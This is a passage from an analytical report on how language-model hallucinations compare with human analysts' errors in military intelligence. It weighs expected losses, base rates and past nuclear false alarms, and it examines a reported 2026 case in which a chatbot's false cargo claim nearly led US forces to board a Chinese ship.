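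Oddly, Llama fell from 7 to 5 when it had to justify its choice. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the explanation leads a small model to a wrong answer consistent with that mistake. That may be right, but they also changed a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. No analyst used the system during the test. A trial of analysts working with it is planned, which would be more informative than comparing the system with analysts.

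Another approach is to weight general test results by military priorities. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026) does this with TrustLLM, a public collection of tests for truthfulness, robustness, safety and similar qualities. Perry, a US Air Force officer, proposes treating language models like junior lieutenants, whose superiors assess them constantly, and concludes that none is perfect but some suit military use better than others. The exercise is useful for deciding which qualities matter, but the underlying tests are still civilian, and a good truthfulness score on TrustLLM doesn't show that a model can reconcile two scouts' reports.

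### Human analysts as the baseline

These error rates don't show that a headquarters would be better off without the model. If an analyst would have made the same mistakes or worse ones, the model's error rate is a reason to use it. People have also produced false intelligence on questions of war and peace without using language models.

On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them, but there was no attack. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the agency's signals reports in a study declassified in 2005. Hanyok found that analysts had misread a message about salvaging damaged boats as preparation for an attack. They had also combined two intercepts into one translation, and the North Vietnamese loss of two "comrades"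 in an earlier version became two "ships" in the later one. About nine-tenths of the relevant intercepts never reached the White House, and most of those contradicted the report of an attack. Hanyok thought that the first misreading was an honest mistake and that staff then shaped the record to fit it.

A language model could have made either of the first two errors, which the previous section called overreach and contradiction. Selecting the evidence afterwards to protect an earlier report is more typical of people.

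The second case involved far more people and time. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that most of the major judgements either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them, which is very close to hallucination as defined here. The claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The committee also found that the public version dropped phrases such as "we judge", which turned estimates into statements of fact.

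Still, those two failures don't give an error rate. They are famous because they were so bad, and historians don't write about the thousands of reports that were right. The best evidence on ordinary work is more favorable to analysts. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would occur from those that would not, and if anything they were underconfident.

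On simple tasks, the best models are more accurate than people, at least on a single try. Kelly and colleagues gave the first prompt of each group to four people with pen and paper. On the prompts used in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, against 96% to 98% for the five best models. The selection should have favoured the people, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least three of the four had solved and that a model had got wrong. People also make things up. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

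### The Air Force's planning contests

The US Air Force has compared staff and machines on a military task in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The task was to produce courses of action for battle-management problems, such as which aircraft or weapons to send against a target. In an early comparison, the staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in seconds. But Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the programme, said in September 2025 that not all of the machine's plans were fully viable and that people would have to keep checking them.

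The software did better in later tests. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software made errors about as often as people did, and that a small change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid plans from 70% to over 90%. In a later run, the Air Force reported, 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

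The 48% matters as much as the 97%. If it is roughly right, a commander who insists on human plans under time pressure gets a bad one about half the time, and critics of military AI can't assume that human planning was safe. Perry notes that many commanders prefer an 80% solution now to a perfect one too late, and by these figures the machine's plans are both quick and good.

Several things weaken the result somewhat. The Air Force wants the programme to succeed, and it evaluated its own experiment. It compared the best of several systems with the staff as a whole. The public accounts mention AI and algorithms but don't make clear how much of the software was a language model. Matching aircraft to targets is also mostly physical calculation, which suits software better than judging an enemy's intentions.

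In the second experiment, two companies' software produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 plans are valid, 1,800 are not, and even at 97% there are 180 bad ones. A staff can argue about each plan when it writes only three, but if it receives 300 per problem, it will look at whichever ones the software ranks first. The ranking therefore needs testing at least as much as the plans do.

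### When the rates are equal

A model and an analyst that each get 10% of questions wrong can still do different amounts of damage, because their errors may be distributed differently. If 100 desks need the answer to the same question and 100 analysts work on it separately, about ten will get it wrong, and they will find that ninety colleagues disagree with them. If all 100 desks instead use one model that always fails on the same questions, every desk will get the same wrong answer to one question in ten. The average error rate is the same, but the desks sharing a model have no conflicting answers to give them a reason to check again.

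Real models fall between these extremes, since only about half of the shortfall that Kelly and colleagues measured came from prompts that a model failed every time. Buying models from several companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often fail on the same prompts. Of the 122 groups of prompts on which at least two models failed, 83 had a single prompt that accounted for half or more of all the failures. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models, from three competing companies, failed on the same variant. Agreement among three models on a convoy's position is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent witnesses.

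Human analysts share errors as well. The agencies that agreed about Iraq's laboratories were relying on the same defector, and the NSA's translation of the Tonkin intercepts misled everyone who read it. But the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the estimate printed its objection. Perry suggests that staffs could use language models to challenge their consensus. This could work if someone sets the models up to do it, and a model set up to check how many of the reports on the laboratories came from one man would have been useful in 2002. By default, though, analysts at a hundred desks who send similar questions to the same model get no such objection.

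People and models tend to fail on different things. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the types of task that were hardest for people were often the easiest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. That is a good argument for having people and models check each other's work, provided that each has time to examine the evidence and not just the other's conclusion.

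Whether a wrong answer expresses doubt also matters. An analyst who is unsure whether the officer on the radio said "fifteen" or "fifty" will usually say so, or at least sound unsure when a colleague asks. Kelly and colleagues had a model read a sample of the wrong answers and mark those that expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Anthropic's models did so in 39% of the prompts they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second model marked the same answers and found less hedging overall, but the companies ranked in the same order. Most wrong answers from all three companies' models therefore came without any warning. The correct answers weren't marked, so the figures don't show whether a hedge is a sign of error.

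Asking the model to show its reasoning only partly solves the problem. Smaller models sometimes made errors when carrying out a simple procedure on a piece of text, and in 42 of 132 such cases the response worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. An analyst who read the whole response would catch the discrepancy, but an officer who received only the last line, copied into an intelligence product, would miss it.

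## What a false answer costs a consumer and what it costs in a crisis

An error rate doesn't show how much harm a model does. A false answer costs little if someone catches it in time, and the ones that get through can cost anything from a few dollars to hundreds of lives. Expected loss combines these into an average cost per answer:

expected loss = P(false) × P(uncaught and acted on) × cost

P(false) is the chance that an answer is false. P(uncaught and acted on) is the chance that nobody catches a false answer and someone acts on it. The cost is the damage from acting on it.

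### Loss per answer and loss per day

The numbers in this table are invented. The consumer answers are about things like refunds and used cars. The crisis answers go to a staff deciding whether to strike, and the example assumes that this staff has a better model and checks its answers more carefully.

| | Consumer | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is false | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that a false answer is uncaught and acted on | 20% | 5% |
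| Cost when that happens | $100 | $1 billion |
| Expected loss per answer | $0.40 | $500,000 |
| Answers per day | 1 billion | 100 |
| Expected loss per day | $400 million | $50 million |

A crisis answer is half as likely to be false as a consumer answer, and a false one is a quarter as likely to get through, but the expected loss per answer is more than a million times higher. Consumers still have a total loss eight times larger because they ask so many more questions. The crisis total would not match theirs until crisis use reached 800 answers a day.

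The two rankings suit different decisions. On these numbers, a company that could halve the error rate of only one of the two products would prevent more harm by choosing the consumer one. An officer deciding how carefully to check a single answer should look at the loss per answer. A check that catches half of the errors now getting through is worth up to $250,000 for each crisis answer and 20 cents for each consumer answer. A week of two analysts' time would cost far less than $250,000, so it would be worth spending on a crisis answer if the crisis allowed it, while few people would spend even a minute checking a consumer answer.

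The losses also differ in how often they occur. In the example, 4 million consumers lose $100 each every day, and some of them will tell the company. The crisis staff has about a 5% chance of a billion-dollar loss on any given day, so it has about a 60% chance of getting through a ten-day crisis without one. If it does, its officers could easily conclude that the model was safe.

The cost is the least certain number in the crisis column. Suppose that one in a thousand of the errors that get through starts a war costing $10 trillion. That adds $5 million to the expected loss per answer, ten times the original figure. If only one in a billion does, the increase is $5. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and it is also hard to put a price on the deaths. The formula is therefore better for estimating the effect of a safeguard than for producing a reliable total.

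The two probabilities could also be worse in a crisis than the table assumes, not least because the staff has less time to check.

### What false answers have cost consumers

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was for the fares and the rest was interest and fees.

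The chatbot's false answer in this case may not have been a hallucination, although people often cite it as one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before ChatGPT came out. It may have repeated a script that an employee had got wrong. The case is still a useful example of a false answer whose costs were small and recoverable. The reply linked to the page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have checked it in a minute or two. Rivers, however, saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

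The court filings are better evidence about language models. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings in cases where someone relied on material that an AI had invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

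The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he told Robert that hallucinations in court are not a major problem. This seems right for the court system as a whole, since American courts alone receive tens of millions of cases a year. However, *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the count leaves out fake citations that got through unnoticed.

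A chatbot's false answer can also harm someone who never saw it. In August 2025 a federal judge in Arizona sanctioned a lawyer over a brief in which 12 of the 19 cited cases were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported", Cronkite News (2025) reported. The lawyer had filed the brief for a client who needed Social Security benefits and was appealing the denial of a claim.

Medical advice can do much more damage. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He went to hospital convinced his neighbour was poisoning him, began to see and hear things that weren't there, and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an old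 version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so ChatGPT may have given him a true statement about something other than food.

The $100 in the table is therefore an average that includes some very large losses. If one in a million uncaught consumer errors killed someone, the 4 million a day would kill about 1,460 people a year.

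Much military use is clerical. If GenAI.mil gives a sergeant the wrong mileage rate for a travel form, an accounts clerk will probably find the error. A consumer who gets a wrong answer about a drug dose is in more danger than this sergeant. The kind of decision matters more than the user's employer, which is only a rough guide to it.

### What changes in a crisis

A crisis decision is usually harder to undo than a consumer's. Air Canada could pay Moffatt back, but correcting the target database after the missile strike on the school in Minab did not bring back the people killed. Some military decisions are reversible. A commander can recall a drone sent to look at a convoy, or a bomber during part of its flight.

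A crisis also leaves less time to find the mistake. The ruling on Moffatt's complaint came 15 months after the chatbot's answer, and the delay cost $36.14 in interest. A president who hears that missiles are coming may have three to seven minutes.

Consumers often suffer the consequences of their own mistakes, which gives them a reason to check a chatbot's answers. A false sentence about a convoy would harm its drivers, nearby civilians, or soldiers whom the staff sends to the wrong place, and none of them will see the sentence. Officers' careers and consciences give them some incentive to check, but the Arizona brief shows how weak professional incentives can be.

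It is less clear which user is better able to check an answer. Anyone can look up an airline's policy or a court case, while an analyst may have only one intercept and no way to ask the speaker what he meant. But the analyst has training, colleagues, and perhaps satellite imagery, whereas the man who ate bromide had no such help and didn't know he needed it.

The biggest difference is probably that a military adversary may gain by planting a false belief or leaving it in place, whereas an opposing lawyer in court gains by exposing a fake citation. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects adversaries to fabricate recordings of leaders and to use language models for disinformation that distorts the signs analysts watch for before an attack. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, is especially worried about language models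 outside the nuclear command system, because their output can enter assessments that later shape a nuclear decision without anyone knowing that a model was involved.

The adversary also responds to mistakes. In a brief included in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, the law professor Ashley Deeks warns that two states' AI systems could interact in ways that neither state intended. She also suggests that an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and concludes that states should hesitate to replace people with systems that are no more accurate. If she is right about forgiveness, the same mistake does more harm when a machine makes it. But that is hard to know, and a government that has just lost a ship may not care whether a person or a machine misread the cargo list.

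### One ship in 10,000

Intelligence staffs often look for things so rare that even an accurate tool's alarms are mostly false. Ships are a realistic example because a chatbot's guess about a Chinese ship has already appeared in an intelligence report.

Suppose that one ship out of 10,000 in a region carries weapons parts. A tool reads the ships' papers. It flags a ship with weapons parts 95% of the time, and it wrongly flags 1% of the other ships, perhaps because a language model in it invented a detail about the cargo. Of the 9,999 innocent ships it will flag about 100. It will probably flag the guilty one too. The chance that a flagged ship really carries weapons parts is

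0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.0094, or about 0.9%

Many people who hear that a tool catches 95% of smugglers and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ships will assume that a flag is nearly always right. They overlook the base rate, which is how common smuggling is among the ships being checked. If one ship in ten carried weapons parts, the same tool's flags would be right about 91% of the time.

More checks help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that one check's mistakes don't depend on another's. The next table assumes that every check is as accurate as the first tool.

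| Independent checks that flag the ship | Chance that it carries weapons parts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One | 0.9% |
| Two | 47% |
| Three | 98.8% |

A second check could be a photograph of the ship being loaded. Asking the same model to reread the same papers would not count as one, and the chance would stay close to 0.9%.

### When a weak claim is enough to act on

A 0.9% chance sounds too low to justify doing anything, but that depends on what the staff might do. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. If the staff acts, it pays for a wrong action with probability 1 − p. If it waits, it pays for a missed threat with probability p. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when

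p > C(wrong action) / [C(wrong action) + C(missed threat)]

where C stands for cost. (This assumes that acting on a real threat stops it and costs nothing extra.) The scoring rule that charges a model for wrong answers has the same form.

Suppose that wrongly stopping and searching a ship costs $100,000 in delays and apologies, and that letting the weapons parts through costs $20 million. The threshold is then about 0.5%, so the navy should search every ship the tool flags, even though it will find nothing on about 99 of every 100. If the navy is instead considering sinking the ship, and sinking an innocent one costs $1 billion, the threshold rises to about 98%, which a ship reaches only after three independent flags.

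Fear of missing a threat lowers the threshold. If the commander comes to believe that the parts are for a weapon that would do $2 billion of damage, the threshold for sinking the ship drops from 98% to 33%. Two flags, which give a probability of 47%, would then be enough. The commander would sink a ship that is more likely than not to be innocent, without any new evidence about its cargo.

This may be rational. If the $2 billion estimate is right, sinking the ship has the lower expected cost of the two options, although a sensible commander would look for a third, such as boarding it. But the damage estimate can itself come from a hallucination. If a model describes ordinary machine parts as "components for a nuclear device", it makes a threat seem more likely and also lowers the probability needed to justify sinking the ship. A consumer rarely faces this problem, because ignoring a chatbot's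 tip about a cheap flight costs at most the price of the flight.

Waiting for more certainty can also be dangerous, as it was for Israel in 1973. In May, Israel called up reserves after warnings that Egypt was about to attack, and no attack came. That October, with Egyptian and Syrian troops massing again, the head of Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely until very late. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Historians disagree about how much the false alarm in May contributed to the failure in October.

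Language models can cause this kind of failure too, when a summary leaves out the one message that pointed to an attack.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

The false nuclear alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, which did not involve language models, are the best record of how officers treat false machine output when they have only minutes to decide and a mistake either way could be catastrophic.

The US warning system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars to track missiles. When either detected something, duty officers at four command posts held a conference. If a threat still seemed possible, a second conference brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a third would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counted these conferences for the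 Senate. From January 1979 through June 1980, there were 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events went to the second level and none to the third, and no attack had taken place.

These figures illustrate the same problem as the ship example, with a base rate even lower than one in 10,000. Hart and Goldwater explain that the sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so false indications were unavoidable. The designers had in effect set a low threshold for holding a conference, because an unnecessary conference does far less harm than a missed attack.

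#### The test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays the explanation Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. The screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Their data also went directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. Those conferring on the alarm judged it false less than six minutes after it began.

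*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters still took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, without the president on board. Accounts differ on how much further the alert went. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered an increased alert for any nuclear forces. Brown's version seems safer to rely on because he was writing in secret within weeks of the event, although he had an obvious interest in reassuring the president.

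The cause was never entirely clear either. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of testing had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

A well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, shows how little time a president might have had to respond to a warning of attack. Robert Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, wrote that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and he waited for a second call to confirm the attack. In that call, the reported number was 2,200. A minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing.

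The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m., too late for a call at 3 a.m. The 1980 alarm began at 2:26 a.m., which fits the time of the call, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits 1979. The details are therefore doubtful, but if the story is roughly true, the second call made things worse by repeating the false number with more conviction, and the third helped because it drew on different instruments.

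#### The chip that wrote twos

The alarms of June 1980 are the closest parallel to a hallucination. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of missiles detected, which was normally zero. A 46-cent chip failed in the equipment that assembled this message, and the equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon 200. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC had bomber crews starting their engines in less than two minutes. Six minutes after the first false number, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screens also showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference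 that the alarm had set off took 32 minutes to end.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The satellites and radars showed no missiles. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. And the numbers differed between command posts.

The sensors had worked, and so had NORAD's analysis of their data. The false numbers came in when a machine wrote up the result for other people to read, as a language model does when it drafts an intelligence product. But instead of random twos, a language model would probably write a believable false number in a sentence that made sense, and every headquarters that received the report would read the same sentence. That would remove two of the officers' three reasons for doubt. The remaining one, the direct data from the sensors, would help only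 if the officers still received it and had time to look at it.

NORAD's staff couldn't see the false numbers at first, because their own screens got the data by another route. After 3 June, engineers added software to catch a repeat of the error, but the software missed the error when it came back on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD later installed a display of what it was sending to everyone else, and SAC's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers.

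#### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983, at a very tense time, Soviet satellites reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He later told the BBC that there was no rule about how long he could think, but that every second he hesitated took time from the country's leaders (BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*).

According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted the warning because an American first strike would have used far more than five missiles, he didn't trust the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that he had also checked for visual confirmation of the launch and found none. Petrov's first reason would not help detect a false alarm from a language model that had learned from its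 training text what a first strike is supposed to look like.

The usual story is that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes this doubtful. The Soviet Union had considered launching its missiles on warning alone and rejected the idea, partly because its radars could not give enough notice and partly because it expected enough missiles to survive an attack. If the alarm had reached the top and the leaders had believed it, they could have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch physically possible. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering one. Petrov's judgement was a good one, and he couldn't have known what his superiors would do. But the plan gave those superiors time to discover the mistake, which probably mattered more than any one officer's nerve. (Russia's published doctrine has since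 2020 allowed for nuclear use on "reliable data" about a missile launch, though Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed.)

#### What the lack of time did

In June 1980 the bomber crews started their engines long before the alarm was over. SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers still on the ground when missiles arrived would be lost. This was sensible by the threshold rule, since starting the engines unnecessarily wastes some fuel and sleep, and so a very small chance of attack justifies it.

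If the adversary is watching, the harm from a false precaution includes whatever the adversary does in response. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert, raise their own, and set off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". SAC's duty officers had no way to estimate in two minutes how the Soviets would respond.

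Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data at every stage. But according to the National Security Archive's summary of the political scientist Scott Sagan's view, officers might have been much quicker to launch the bombers if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Both views fit the evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the two countries. In a crisis, the officers would have thought an attack more likely from the start, and the same false data could reasonably have convinced them. The success of human judgement in 1979 and 1980 is therefore weaker evidence about a crisis than it looks.

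Brown also told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who stayed confused for a while after they knew the data were false, could have coped with a real attack that began during that time.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists misplaced trust and shorter decision times among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk, but it also says AI could help by giving leaders more time. If a model assembles reports in one minute instead of ten, for example, a commander can use the nine minutes saved to check them, but may choose to decide sooner instead.

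Another way to limit the damage is to restrict how AI-assisted warning data is used, as the political scientist Benjamin Zala recommends in Erskine's collection. He favours tasks such as working out how to evade an attack. If the warning is false, moving a ship out of the way wastes fuel, but firing back could start a war.

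## How a chatbot's guess became an intelligence report

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot and was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with it. It is the most detailed public case of a language model's error reaching commanders as intelligence, and almost everything known about it comes from their article.

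### From the manifest to the boarding teams

The analyst worked at the Hawaii-based US Special Operations Command Pacific and asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) describes this as a request to analyse the manifest. Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, writes that the question was about intelligence reporting on the manifest. If Ornedo's wording is more exact, the analyst may never have had the manifest. Nobody has published the question, and its wording could matter a lot. For example, "Could this ship be carrying weapons parts?" suggests an answer, unlike "What is this ship carrying?"

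The chatbot combined open-source intelligence (published material such as shipping records and news) with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) that the government already held. From these, it generated the false claim that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst was in the best position to stop the claim, because they knew that a chatbot had produced it and could have looked for the components in the underlying material. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst did not notice the error.

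The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated widely within the military. The published accounts don't mention a review before it went out, though there may have been one. They also don't mention whether the report cited the intercepts or gave a level of confidence. Readers probably couldn't tell that the central claim came from a chatbot, since officials discovered this only later.

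Commanders treated the report as accurate. Boarding teams got ready and military aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI to help produce it, and determined that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

The ship was in US Central Command's area, while the analyst worked for a command responsible for the Pacific. The accounts don't identify the forces that were going to board the ship. If those forces belonged to Central Command, the officers planning the operation were relying on a document from an office thousands of miles away and couldn't ask the analyst in person how anyone knew what was on board.

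### How good the evidence is

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes part of CNN's story, which cites four sources. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Two said aircraft were in the air, and one of these also described the boarding preparations. Only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

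That last phrase is the least certain part of the story, because it depends on what China would have done. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. China had agreed to that inspection, though, and an armed boarding during a war would have been much more dangerous. Still, a serious diplomatic incident seems more likely than a war with China. The Yinhe case also shows that US intelligence could make this kind of mistake long before it had chatbots.

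The military has neither confirmed nor denied the account. Raw Story reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, while Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, says they did not respond. A defence official later told Ornedo that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning.

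CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN also did not specify where the ship was going. It is therefore only an assumption, though a natural one, that the parts were meant for Iran.

The model is also unknown, including whether it was a commercial chatbot or one built by the government. It had access to secret intercepts, which suggests it was an approved tool on a classified network. Otherwise the analyst must have pasted secrets into a public chatbot, and CNN's sources would probably have mentioned such a serious breach. The type of tool may not have affected the error much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Without the model's name, outsiders cannot look up how often it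 makes things up or test whether a newer one would have made the same mistake.

This was reportedly not the first such error. The Maritime Executive attributes that claim to CNN's "sources", while Sommer (2026), reposting a newsletter, attributes it to a single source. Neither describes an earlier case or gives a number. The claim is plausible, given how often models make mistakes and how many people in the military now use them, but it isn't enough to estimate how common such reports are.

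Little new information has come out since September. Three senators demanded an investigation of what they called a "potential AI-hallucination", according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their letter relied on public reports, so it does not confirm CNN's account. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026), published on 8 October, added only the senators' demand. The basic account is probably right, because four people described the plans and the Pentagon has not disputed it. However, outsiders can't check it.

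### Did the chatbot invent the cargo?

The published facts fit several kinds of error. If nothing in the files mentioned weapons parts, the chatbot fabricated them. If the manifest listed something that could be a weapons part, the conclusion may have gone further than the evidence supported. Vacuum pumps, carbon fibre and frequency converters, for example, have ordinary industrial uses but also go into the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

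The chatbot could also have mixed up two ships, connecting an intercept about one with the cargo of another. This is easy to do, since ships change names and people spell those names differently. Or one of the open sources may have been wrong, perhaps because someone planted a false story, in which case the error may not have been a hallucination.

The Maritime Executive treats the error as an invention, writing that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". CNN's wording, as Slashdot quotes it, is that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying", which sounds more like a wrong description of real goods. Overreach also better explains how the claim got past the analyst, who might have glanced at the sources and found real pumps and a real intercept. It therefore seems the most likely explanation, but a verb in a news story is weak evidence, and the analyst may not have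 looked at the sources at all.

The answer would show which check was missing. Requiring a quoted passage for every claim would probably have exposed a fabrication, but not overreach. Someone could have exposed a mix-up between ships by comparing their registration numbers, which stay the same when a ship changes its name.

### How a claim loses its history

A full record of the claim's origin and every later change would identify the manifest and the intercepts, show which sentences the chatbot added, and note how sure the analyst was of each step. A reader could use this record to check any step. Without it, the reader has only the final sentence and the name of the organisation that sent it.

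Rewriting can remove the record of where a claim came from, even if nobody means to deceive. The wording of the real report is not public, so the example in this table is invented.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Manifest | Vacuum pumps, 40 units |
| Intercept | A caller says that "the institute" is waiting for its pumps |
| Chatbot's answer | The pumps may be for an institute that has reportedly worked on uranium enrichment, which could indicate a link to a nuclear weapons programme |
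| Draft report | The ship is probably carrying pumps for a nuclear weapons programme |
| Summary line | Ship carrying nuclear weapons components |

The chatbot's answer leaves out that pumps have ordinary uses and that the caller never named the ship. The draft drops the institute and replaces two or three doubts with a single "probably". The summary line drops the pumps, the only thing anyone had seen on a list. Each version is a fairly natural way to shorten the one before.

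Suppose there is a 60% chance that the caller meant this shipment. If so, there is a 50% chance that the institute works on weapons, and if it does, a 50% chance that the pumps are for that work. The chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. But an officer who read only the summary line would reasonably think the claim was almost certain.

People also drop hedges when they shorten reports. The public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, for example, left out "we judge." But a colleague who changed "may" to "is" might remember the reason, or at least the doubt. A chatbot asked why it made the same change will generate a plausible explanation, which may have nothing to do with how it produced the sentence. If the analyst saved the original conversation, that is better evidence.

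According to Schuler, the report's familiar layout apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Intelligence organisations use standard formats mainly so that busy readers can find the date, place and main judgement quickly. Readers also learn from experience that documents in this format usually come from trained people who have checked their sources.

That inference used to be fairly sound, because a proper report took time to write, and a person who spent an hour on one would probably notice a gap in the evidence. A language model can produce the same layout in seconds whether or not anyone has examined the evidence, so the format is now a much weaker sign of care. A tidy report containing a chatbot's guess can create the "false confidence" in information reaching leaders that Shanahan warns about in his essay on nuclear command.

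### Counting the same report twice

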